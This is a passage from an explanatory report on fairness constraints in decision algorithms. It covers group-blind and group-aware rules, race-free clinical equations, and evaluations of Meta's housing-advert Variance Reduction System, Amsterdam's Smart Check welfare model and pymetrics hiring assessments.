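The theorem does not apply to equalised odds, because that constraint equalises two rates at once. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that group-specific thresholds for equalised odds lowered performance by a similar amount in every group.

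### Group-blind rules

A group-blind rule has to treat a man and a woman with the same features alike. It can narrow a gap between men and women only by favouring features that are more common among women, or by penalising features that are more common among men. The best such rule approves a person with features $x$ if

$$\eta(x) > c + \lambda\,\nu(x),$$

where, for demographic parity,

$$\nu(x) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid x)}{P(A=1)} - \frac{P(A=0 \mid x)}{P(A=0)}.$$

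This number is positive for features that are more common in the advantaged group and negative for those more common in the disadvantaged group. Yang and colleagues call people with these features "advantaged-like" and "disadvantaged-like", respectively. For equal opportunity, $\nu(x)$ compares how common the features are among qualified people only, and for equal false positive rates, among unqualified people only.

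Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 20 of the women have full-time jobs. The lender approves these 80 applicants and no one else, so the approval rates are 60% for men and 20% for women. A regulator then limits the gap between the rates to 20 percentage points. If the lender can't use applicants' sex, it can't refuse men with full-time jobs without also refusing women with full-time jobs. If it refuses half of the 80 at random, it will approve 30 men and 10 women on average. The gap falls from 40 points to 20, but women's approval rate also falls, from 20% to 10%.

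The lender could also narrow the gap by approving half of the applicants without full-time jobs, who include 80 women and 40 men. Which option is better for the lender depends on how likely each kind of applicant is to repay. In the table, the chance of repayment depends only on whether the applicant has a full-time job, and the lender considers both kinds of mistake equally bad.

| Chance of repaying (with / without a full-time job) | Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Expected correct decisions lost |
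|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% | No constraint | 60 | 20 | – |
| 60% / 20% | Group-aware | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 60% / 20% | Group-blind | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| 90% / 45% | No constraint | 60 | 20 | – |
| 90% / 45% | Group-aware | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| 90% / 45% | Group-blind | 80 | 60 | 6 |

In the first case, the group-blind rule lowers both approval rates. In the second, it raises both, and women get more loans than under the group-aware rule. In both cases, the lender makes more mistakes under the group-blind rule because it has to change decisions about some people even though those changes don't help close the gap.

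Yang and colleagues give a condition for each outcome. They define

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{\eta(x)-c}{\nu(x)},$$

which works like a price. For an advantaged-like person whom the lender currently approves, it is the cost of a refusal for each unit of the gap that the refusal closes. For a disadvantaged-like person whom the lender currently refuses, it is the corresponding cost of an approval. The lender changes the cheapest decisions first.

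- If the highest $\zeta$ among advantaged-like people is no greater than the lowest among disadvantaged-like people, refusing is always cheaper, and neither group's rate rises.
- If the lowest $\zeta$ among advantaged-like people is greater than the highest among disadvantaged-like people, approving is always cheaper, and neither group's rate falls.

In the example, $\nu$ is 1 for applicants with full-time jobs and −2/3 for the others. The prices are therefore 0.1 for refusing and 0.45 for approving in the first case, and 0.4 for refusing and 0.075 for approving in the second case. When the prices of refusing and approving overlap, the lender may do some of both, and the two groups' rates can move in the same or opposite directions.

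The 20 women with full-time jobs are what Yang and colleagues call masked candidates. They belong to the disadvantaged group but have features typical of the advantaged one, so a rule that penalises those features also penalises them. The 40 men without full-time jobs are masked in the other direction because they resemble the women the constraint is meant to help, and in the second case 20 of them get loans as a result.

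A stricter tolerance can make matters worse. In the first case, the optimal way to close the gap completely is to refuse everybody. When the prices overlap, the disadvantaged group's rate may fall below its original level at a loose tolerance and rise above it at a strict one. Hu and Chen found similarly uneven changes with a linear classifier, perhaps partly because it depends on shared features.

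Women's precision can also rise or fall. It rises if the women who lose approval are the least qualified of those approved, and falls if they are the most qualified. Either can happen because which women the rule refuses depends partly on how much their features resemble men's.

### Using group data only in training

Engineers had been building such group-blind rules for years before Yang and colleagues analysed them. The training program uses group membership to search for a rule with more equal results, but the finished rule does not use it. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) tested one such method, which penalises any correlation between group membership and the score.

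The first test used invented hiring records in which the employer had hired purely on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. The records also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring, and women had longer hair on average. The method made the hiring rates nearly equal by rewarding long hair. As a result, the model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

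They then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features revealed little about an applicant's sex, and a model using them to tell a random woman from a random man was right only 59% of the time. Even so, the method changed decisions according to how male or female an applicant's record looked. Of the 43 people it newly rejected, five were women with records more typical of men.

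Although the five women lost out, women as a group gained relative to men. Their admission rate rose from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the most the method could achieve. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further loss in accuracy of less than one percentage point.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table shows the share of each group that received the positive prediction, with the protected group first. The ratio is the first share divided by the second.

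| Prediction | Groups | Shares before | Shares after | Ratio before and after | Ratio with group thresholds at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women / men | 8% / 25% | 7% / 24% | 31% → 29% | 53% |
| Customer subscribes | Married / others | 3% / 4% | 3% / 3% | 82% → 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Women / men | 10% / 12% | 21% / 25% | 88% → 85% | 100% |
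| Employee leaves | Married / others | 8% / 12% | 8% / 11% | 65% → 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Married / others | 15% / 30% | 16% / 19% | 49% → 84% | 100% |

On the income data, both sexes received slightly fewer favourable predictions, and the ratio between their rates got worse. On the credit card data, where the prediction is unfavourable, the share of each sex receiving it roughly doubled, and accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Yang and colleagues' theorem allows both groups' rates to change in the same direction, but it can't explain a failure to narrow the gap. Lipton and colleagues attribute the credit card result to the method, which only approximates the constraint.

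They also prove that no group-blind rule can be more accurate than group-specific thresholds that produce the same selection rates. A lender using group-specific thresholds can also require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses an approval. If the other features reveal the group completely, a powerful enough model will in effect reconstruct those thresholds, even though group membership is not one of its inputs.

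When a model cannot use sex directly, engineers also have a reason to add features that predict sex but not ability. This may affect applicants' choices too. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that an admissions model can reach parity by favouring fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over fields such as machine learning. This would penalise women who want to enter fields dominated by men.

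### What unawareness costs on its own

A decision rule may have to ignore group membership but not have to equalise anything across groups. In the earlier diabetes example, demographic parity could worsen screening for both Asian and white Americans. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used the same national survey to show the effect of leaving race out of the model.

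Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. A model that uses only age and body mass index therefore underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model estimates a risk of about 1.15%, below the 1.5% threshold for screening. The actual rate among Asian patients with that estimate is close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, the model estimates 1.9%, but the actual rate is 1.3%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one they could expect to be better off without.

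Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors prove a general version of this result in their 2023 paper. If group membership adds information about risk that the other features lack, and some people are near the threshold, no blind rule can be best for patients. Their second example is from criminal justice. Women with a score of seven on COMPAS, which ignores sex, reoffend about 55% of the time, and men with the same score about 65%. A judge who detains everybody with a score of seven or more therefore holds women to a stricter standard.

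The loss from a blind rule can still be small. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) valued the burden of a test at $100 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at $7,000. A test is then worth $40 to a patient with a 2% risk, because $0.02 \times 7{,}000 - 100 = 40$. Using race in the model would be worth about $7.70 per Asian patient on average, $1.60 per white patient, and five cents or less per Black or Hispanic patient.

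The gains are so small because most patients are far from the threshold. Leaving out race changes the recommendation for 16% of Asian patients, 7% of white patients and 3% to 4% of Black and Hispanic patients. Those whose recommendation changes have risks close to the 1.5% threshold, where the test does them little good or harm. If a tight budget allowed screening for only the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would rise to about 6%. Patients near it would then have much more to lose from a missed test, and Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would benefit minority patients about ten times as much.

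Evidence from cancer care is less clear. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. They predicted each patient's risk of recurrence within three years and flagged anyone above 5%, so that doctors could monitor them more closely. The table compares a model without race and ethnicity to one that includes them. Net benefit weighs the recurrences a model catches against its false alarms, and is shown as a percentage of the highest possible benefit.

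| Group | Recurrences missed (without / with race) | False positive rate (without / with race) | Net benefit (without / with race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7% / 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5% / 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2% / 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7% / 67.5% |

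The model without race missed a larger share of recurrences in all three minority groups, but it also produced fewer false alarms for them. Its net benefit was higher for Black and white patients and lower for the other two groups. Fewer than 80 of the Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the difference between missing 8.3% and 7.0% of recurrences is about one person. Khor and colleagues conclude that omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients. Their results support this better for Asian patients than for Black patients.

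### Race-free clinical equations

Hospitals have already removed race from several widely used equations, with mixed results for Black patients. The clearest benefit is in kidney medicine. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and for two decades the standard equations raised the estimate for Black patients, by 16% in one version. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. With the 16% increase, a Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 would have had a reported value of about 21, and could not have started building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

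American transplant centres had to stop using race in the equation that estimates kidney function in July 2022, and later had to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at a Chicago hospital. Of 274 Black patients who were eligible for a review, 109 got time back, an average of 2.7 years each, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Another 104 got none because the hospital could not find the old blood tests it needed. The study did not measure how many of the 27 would have had a transplant anyway. Because kidneys are scarce, moving some patients up the list makes others wait longer.

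It is less clear whether the new estimate is more accurate. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* (2025) found it more accurate for both Black and white people. The paper also cites an estimate that switching would raise diagnoses of chronic kidney disease by 11% among Black adults and lower them by 20% among everyone else. But Khor and colleagues cite studies in which leaving out race made the equation underestimate Black patients' kidney function.

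The answer matters because the same lower estimate can also limit a patient's cancer treatment. Doctors reduce the dose of some cancer drugs, or withhold them, when the kidneys work poorly. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation with the records of 340 Black patients from early drug trials. Removing the race term from the older equation increased the number who would have been ineligible or had their dose adjusted. The increase ranged from 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. These patients would avoid an overdose if the lower estimate is right, but would get too little treatment if it is wrong.

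In 2023, the American Thoracic Society also recommended replacing lung function equations that compared patients with healthy people of their own race. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) reports that adjusting for race had not improved predictions of patients' health and may have led doctors to miss emphysema in Black patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) reports that the new equations classify more Black patients' results and fewer white patients' results as abnormal. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) adds that the change may improve Black patients' access to lung transplants.

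Removing race has the opposite effect in models where including it raises a patient's predicted risk. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (2025) examined a model used to help decide who needs more frequent screening. Without race and ethnicity, the model flagged a smaller share of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, and a larger share of the Asian and white women who did.

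In heart medicine, the effect of removing race from a risk model depends on the population. Mensah (2026) recounts in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that cardiologists have moved to PREVENT, a set of risk equations without race. But *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) kept race in its model, because leaving it out would have understated a typical Black patient's risk by about three percentage points. In that study, 35.9% of Black patients had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years, against 20.7% of white patients. By contrast, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) found that using the race-free kidney equation in heart-risk estimates for 21,617 people in Amsterdam hardly changed the results.

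The kidney and lung equations had used race to make Black patients' results look healthier, so dropping it made more of them eligible for care. The breast cancer model had used race to identify a higher risk in Black patients, so dropping it made fewer of them eligible. Including race can also make up for poor records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) argues that family history is less reliably recorded for Black patients, and that a colorectal cancer model can allow for this only if race is one of its inputs.

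### Language models and job applications

The assumption that fairness means ignoring group membership has also shaped tests of language models. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating every group identically. But the correct answer to some questions depends on the group. American law requires men but not women to register for a military draft. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap.

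Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test this. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of them and treats the groups alike in the other half, so a model can't do well by always or never differentiating. Four of the eight sets of questions concern facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a country. The other four depend on values, such as whether a stereotype does more harm to one group than another, and readers may reject the researchers' answers to these.

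In tests of ten models, existing ways of reducing bias could backfire. In one case, telling a model to avoid bias made it less willing to recognise a factual difference between groups. The models date from early 2025 or before, and a wrong quiz answer is quite different from a wrong decision about a person. Still, a developer who judged progress by older benchmarks could not detect the problem.

Human decision makers can also respond badly when a rule hides information from them. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, partly to help Black men, who are more likely to have one. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. Among employers that had to remove the question,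 white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr suggest that employers who could no longer see criminal records guessed from race, and overestimated the real difference between the groups. Employers could still infer race from applicants' names, so the experiment tests the effect of hiding a useful fact while leaving a proxy for it visible.

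### The case for blind rules

American law gives institutions strong reasons to avoid group-aware rules. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, courts treat government policies that classify people by race or sex as suspect and examine them closely. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from basing decisions on such characteristics. In its 2023 ruling on college admissions, the Supreme Court still let colleges consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. In Europe, data protection law can restrict even the collection of information about characteristics such as race.

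A group-blind rule can still be unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The employer's motives did not matter, because the requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job. A firm that worries about both kinds of claim may choose a group-blind rule with a constraint on its results, the combination that can make both groups worse off. When Lipton and colleagues wrote, it was unsettled whether training such a rule on group data was itself lawful.

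Whatever the law says, many people object on moral grounds to having a decision about them rest on an average for their group. In medicine, a race-specific score may encourage doctors and patients to believe that races differ innately, when differences in disease often reflect how people live and how society treats them. It may also stigmatise patients or reduce their trust in doctors. The categories are also crude. "Asian", for example, covers populations with very different rates of disease.

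Coots and colleagues think these reasons may be enough to leave race out of diabetes screening, where using it has little medical benefit. The argument is weaker where the stakes are higher, and ignoring group membership doesn't always treat individuals equally, as the COMPAS scores show. Some clinical models avoid this choice. Khor and colleagues mention cases in which researchers replaced race with other measurements and kept the same accuracy for each group. But this only works with the right measurements. When Coots and colleagues added family history, income and several other facts to the diabetes model, it still misjudged risk by race.

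### What the theorem leaves out

Yang and colleagues assume that the institution knows everyone's exact chance of being qualified, but developers have to estimate it from limited data, so a group-aware rule can do harm that the theorem rules out. When Khor and colleagues trained a separate model for each racial group, the models became worse at ranking patients by risk in every group, probably because some groups were small. AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for Hispanic patients and from 0.79 to 0.74 for Black patients. Rodolfa and colleagues found the same problem with the Kansas jail data.

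Limited data also make it hard to tell why a group-blind rule failed. Most of the image networks that lost accuracy in both groups classified people from the picture alone. Overfitting is still the more likely cause, but some of the loss could have occurred even with unlimited data, because the networks had to treat people with similar pictures alike.

The theorem is also about approvals, whether or not they help the people approved. In the lending simulations, a repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. With those score changes, women lose 300 points in total in the first case of the full-time jobs example, because 12 of the 20 with loans repay and 8 default. The group-blind constraint levels their approvals down to 10, which leaves them better off because it also halves the loss. In the second case, women gain 1,050 points with no constraint. The constraint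 levels their approvals up to 60, but 24 of the 60 default, so women lose 900 points instead.

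## What happened when fairness constraints were deployed

Hospitals have applied a fairness constraint, the race-free kidney equation, to real patients. Outside researchers and journalists have examined three other systems that were adjusted for fairness and then used on the public: Meta's delivery of housing adverts, Amsterdam's screening of welfare applications, and hiring assessments by the vendor pymetrics. Telling whether an adjustment harmed a group requires comparing the group's results with and without it. Of these three, only the evaluation of Meta's system made that comparison on real people.

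### Meta's settlement over housing adverts

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose a target audience, and Meta's algorithms select which people in that audience see the advert. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing advert system discriminated against users by race, sex and other characteristics, and the two sides announced a settlement the same day. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta had to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and build a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

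VRS compares the people who see an advert with its eligible audience, meaning recent users who fit the advertiser's criteria. The variance of an advert is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|,$$

where $d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the times Meta showed this advert, and $e_g$ is the group's share of all the adverts that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. If women saw half of all adverts but make up only 40% of the showings of a flat to rent, the variance is 10%. Zero variance would be a form of demographic parity, adjusted for how many adverts each group sees.

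Adverts compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that each advert's score is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user responds, plus a measure of quality. VRS multiplies the bid. Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02, giving it a total score of 0.12, and a rival advert scores 0.15. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the housing advert's score to 0.17, and it wins.

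Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) can also lower bids. Raising bids for the under-served group and lowering them for the other group both close the gap, but only raising them shows the advert to more people. The program that picks the bid multiplier is group-blind, because it uses a summary of each user's activity and not their sex or race. Meta does use group data to measure the variance, and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

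In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026. The targets set the share of housing adverts whose variance must be within 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, checks the results. The table compares Guidehouse's first report, from June 2023, with its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024. Both columns cover adverts that Meta showed more than 1,000 times.

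| Variance | First report (target / result) | May to August 2024 (target / result) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% / 89.7% | 91.7% / 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% / 81.6% | 84.5% / 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% / 77.2% | 81.0% / 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% / 56.7% | 61.0% / 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods, but Imana and colleagues point out that it could do so without giving anyone a better chance of seeing a housing advert. The targets count showings, not people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. The settlement also doesn't prevent total delivery from falling, so Meta could comply by levelling down.

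Each advert counts equally towards the targets, however often it is shown. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, 19% of the adverts accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could leave most showings uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues present no evidence that Meta does this.

### Testing Meta's system with paired adverts

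Imana and colleagues then ran two copies of each advert, one labelled as housing, which switches VRS on, and one unlabelled. Meta may reject housing adverts that lack the label, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, education (two adverts), insurance and a financial service. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Its audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Running the six adverts with three sets of audiences, and testing race and sex separately, made 36 pairs.

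In all 18 pairs that tested race, VRS reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%. Differences between men and women were small to begin with, below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS adverts themselves, which biases the results in favour of VRS. But a separate estimate, based on the number of listed voters whom Meta matched to accounts, gave almost the same shares.

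The adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. With a fixed budget, these are two measures of the same loss. VRS is the likely cause, since the copies differed only in their label. However, they went to different lists of voters so that they would not bid against each other, and therefore faced different competition from other advertisers.

It is harder to say whether the protected group lost, because Imana and colleagues break down reach with and without VRS for only one advert, for a hair product. They expected Meta to show it mostly to Black women, so VRS should have helped white people and men. In four of the six pairs, the under-served group and the other group both saw less of the advert with VRS. Three of those four pairs compared men with women. In a fifth pair, the advert reached far fewer people in one group, with no matching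 gain in the other. This is levelling down on a live system, but nobody is much worse off for missing a hair product advert, and Black users are not the under-served group here.

For a housing advert that under-serves Black users, the result would depend on the size of the gap. Suppose Black users make up 42% of the eligible audience, as in these tests, and reach falls by the average 9.8%. Suppose also that each group's share of people reached equals its share of showings.

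| Black share of people reached without VRS | Black users reached without VRS | Black users reached with VRS | White users reached without VRS | White users reached with VRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 320 | 379 | 680 | 523 |
| 40% | 400 | 379 | 600 | 523 |

In the first row, VRS closes a ten-point gap, and Black users gain even though the advert reaches fewer people. In the second, the gap is only two points, and closing it doesn't make up for the lost reach. The break-even gap is about four points. In the hair product test, the gaps between men and women were usually small, which may be why both sexes so often lost.

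Meta later extended VRS to employment and credit adverts, where it has no legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advert as employment or credit, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black. The figure was 60% to 65% without VRS and 43% to 44% with the housing label. The voluntary version therefore changed the audience much less than the housing version did, at least for this advert.

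Meta has defended the system in two posts by Roy Austin, its vice president of civil rights. *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (Austin, 2022) announced a method that would cover age as well as sex and estimated race, though the eventual targets leave age out. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), he describes VRS as a way to make an advert's audience resemble the people eligible to see it, and reports that the outside reviewer confirmed Meta's compliance. He also argues that Meta could not wait for the industry to agree on what fairness in advertising means. Both posts predate the 2025 evaluation, and neither discusses reach or cost.

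### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. Being flagged for investigation is an unfavourable decision here, so the disadvantaged group is the one whose honest applicants the model flags more often. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports on an investigation of the project by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

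Early tests showed bias, and the city revised the model. The blog post The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model used 15 criteria, none of them a sensitive characteristic, and that the city reweighted the training data. In a common version of reweighting, each case with group $a$ and label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}.$$

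Suppose the records cover 100 migrants and 100 Dutch nationals, and past investigators found problems with 30 of the migrants' applications and 10 of the Dutch nationals'. The formula gives each of the migrants' problem cases a weight of two-thirds and each of the Dutch nationals' a weight of two. Both groups then have a weighted total of 20 problem cases, so the model no longer learns that migrants are more often at fault. However, the weights balance only the groups that the engineers choose, and only in the old records.

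The city then tried the revised model on live applications. It was still neither fair nor effective, according to the investigation as republished by the Pulitzer Center. The Rainforest Journalism Fund adds that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system as a result. According to the blog The Digital Speaker, the model first unfairly flagged migrants and men, then later flagged Dutch nationals and women instead. The blog is a weak source for such an important detail, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund also reports the bias against women.

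If the reversal happened as described, migrants fared better and women worse under the corrected model than under the earlier version. The reweighting could have caused this by moving mistakes from one group to another, but so could a difference between the people in the old records and those who applied during the pilot. To separate the two causes, the city would have to run both versions on the same live applications. A comparison with caseworkers choosing whom to investigate without a model would show whether applicants were better off before Smart Check existed.

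Smart Check failed despite careful procedure. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide, and gives September 2023 as the end date. Stopping after a pilot kept the harm from spreading to every later applicant.

### The pymetrics hiring assessments

Job applicants at pymetrics' clients play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in pymetrics' database. The model recommends applicants who score at least 0.5. An applicant without a recommendation will probably never reach a human recruiter.

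In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) states that it removes bias from every model before use, to comply with American equal employment rules. Under the usual test, the four-fifths (or 80%) rule, a position has adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. In an earlier audit that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

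In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined records of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Selection rate across all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
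|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 0.8% | – |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 0.5% | – |

Across all positions together, the lowest ratio between groups' selection rates is 52.5 to 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar overall result. But pooling can hide large differences within each employer. If one employer's model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and another's does the reverse, both groups have an overall rate of 50%, even though the first employer's model recommends Black applicants at only 0.67 times the rate of white applicants.

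The percentages in the table are corrected for the false alarms that testing hundreds of positions will produce. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. If the models in the affected positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

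These numbers show that the constraint failed to protect people, but not that it caused harm, because Bommasani and colleagues had no unconstrained models for comparison. Without pymetrics's effort to remove bias, Black applicants might have done even worse, though some positions might have had smaller gaps.

One plausible reason for the failure is that pymetrics enforced the rule before it knew who would apply. Its white paper warns that the applicant pool can strongly affect the results, and promises frequent checks once a model is in use. Image researchers found the same weakness when they enforced equality on training data and tested it on new pictures. The earlier audit could not settle the matter because it covered seven models, while the later records involve 555.

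About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the study probably misses some affected people and positions. It has no independent measure of who would have done the job well, and it does not follow applicants to the final hiring decision. Adverse impact can lead to a legal investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Fortune (2026) reported that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

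Bommasani and colleagues also found that applicants rejected by one employer were more likely to be rejected by others. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. Gradwohl and colleagues showed, using a model of competing lenders, that correlated rejections can make a market unfair if they affect one group more than another. But in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, rejections followed the pattern expected of independent decisions.

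### Corrections that helped

Correcting the kidney equation produced the clearest gain for a protected group. The Chicago hospital compared the same Black patients' waiting times before and after the correction, so there is little doubt that the correction caused the added time, though the effect on transplants is less certain. The health-cost algorithm's new label was also expected to benefit Black patients, but the evidence is a calculation on past records.

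On Meta's own platform, Imana and colleagues split the same $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared these with a single VRS advert to the combined audience, again in 36 pairs. In the great majority of pairs, splitting the budget reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women than VRS did, at a lower cost per person.

Much of the lost reach therefore came from how Meta built VRS, not from balancing delivery itself. This fits the earlier finding that group-aware rules can achieve equality with smaller losses than group-blind ones, though differences in auction prices may also have contributed. Because the comparison was with VRS and not with an ordinary advert, it does not show that every group gains relative to no constraint. An equal budget also does not guarantee equal delivery. Housing advertisers could not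 split the budget by group themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them options to target people by race or sex, so Meta would have to do it for them.

### The records that operators would have to publish

An outsider could judge a deployed constraint much better if its operator published the following:

- Each group's results with and without the constraint, on the same or randomly chosen cases. A vendor can often produce these without exposing anyone to a worse decision. For Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics ran a sample of past applicants through 495 models, most of which had never assessed them. It could run past applicants through unconstrained versions in the same way.
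- The number of people affected in each group, as well as the gap between groups. For Meta this means people reached and not showings. For a welfare check it means honest applicants whom the model flagged.
- Separate results for each job, employer or size of campaign. Official guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers, which would hide the differences that Bommasani and colleagues found.
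- The total number of favourable decisions and the cost of the constraint. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, proposes that platforms avoid levelling down and keep any extra cost to advertisers visible and as small as possible. Nobody can check either without these figures.
- What happened after the decision, such as whether an investigation found anything wrong or whether a recommended applicant was hired and did well.
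- How the operator determined people's groups, and for how many it could not. Guidehouse found in simulated data that Meta's variance changed with the level of certainty required before assigning someone a race.
- Dated versions of the model, so that researchers can match a change in results to a change in the system.

Amsterdam released several versions of Smart Check and data on its live decisions after journalists made a public records request. Private companies don't usually face such requests. Imana and colleagues had to buy adverts to test VRS, and even Guidehouse gets only summary data from Meta, with no data on costs. Bommasani and colleagues fear that findings like theirs will discourage vendors from sharing records or asking applicants about race. They want legislators to consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for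 very large online platforms.
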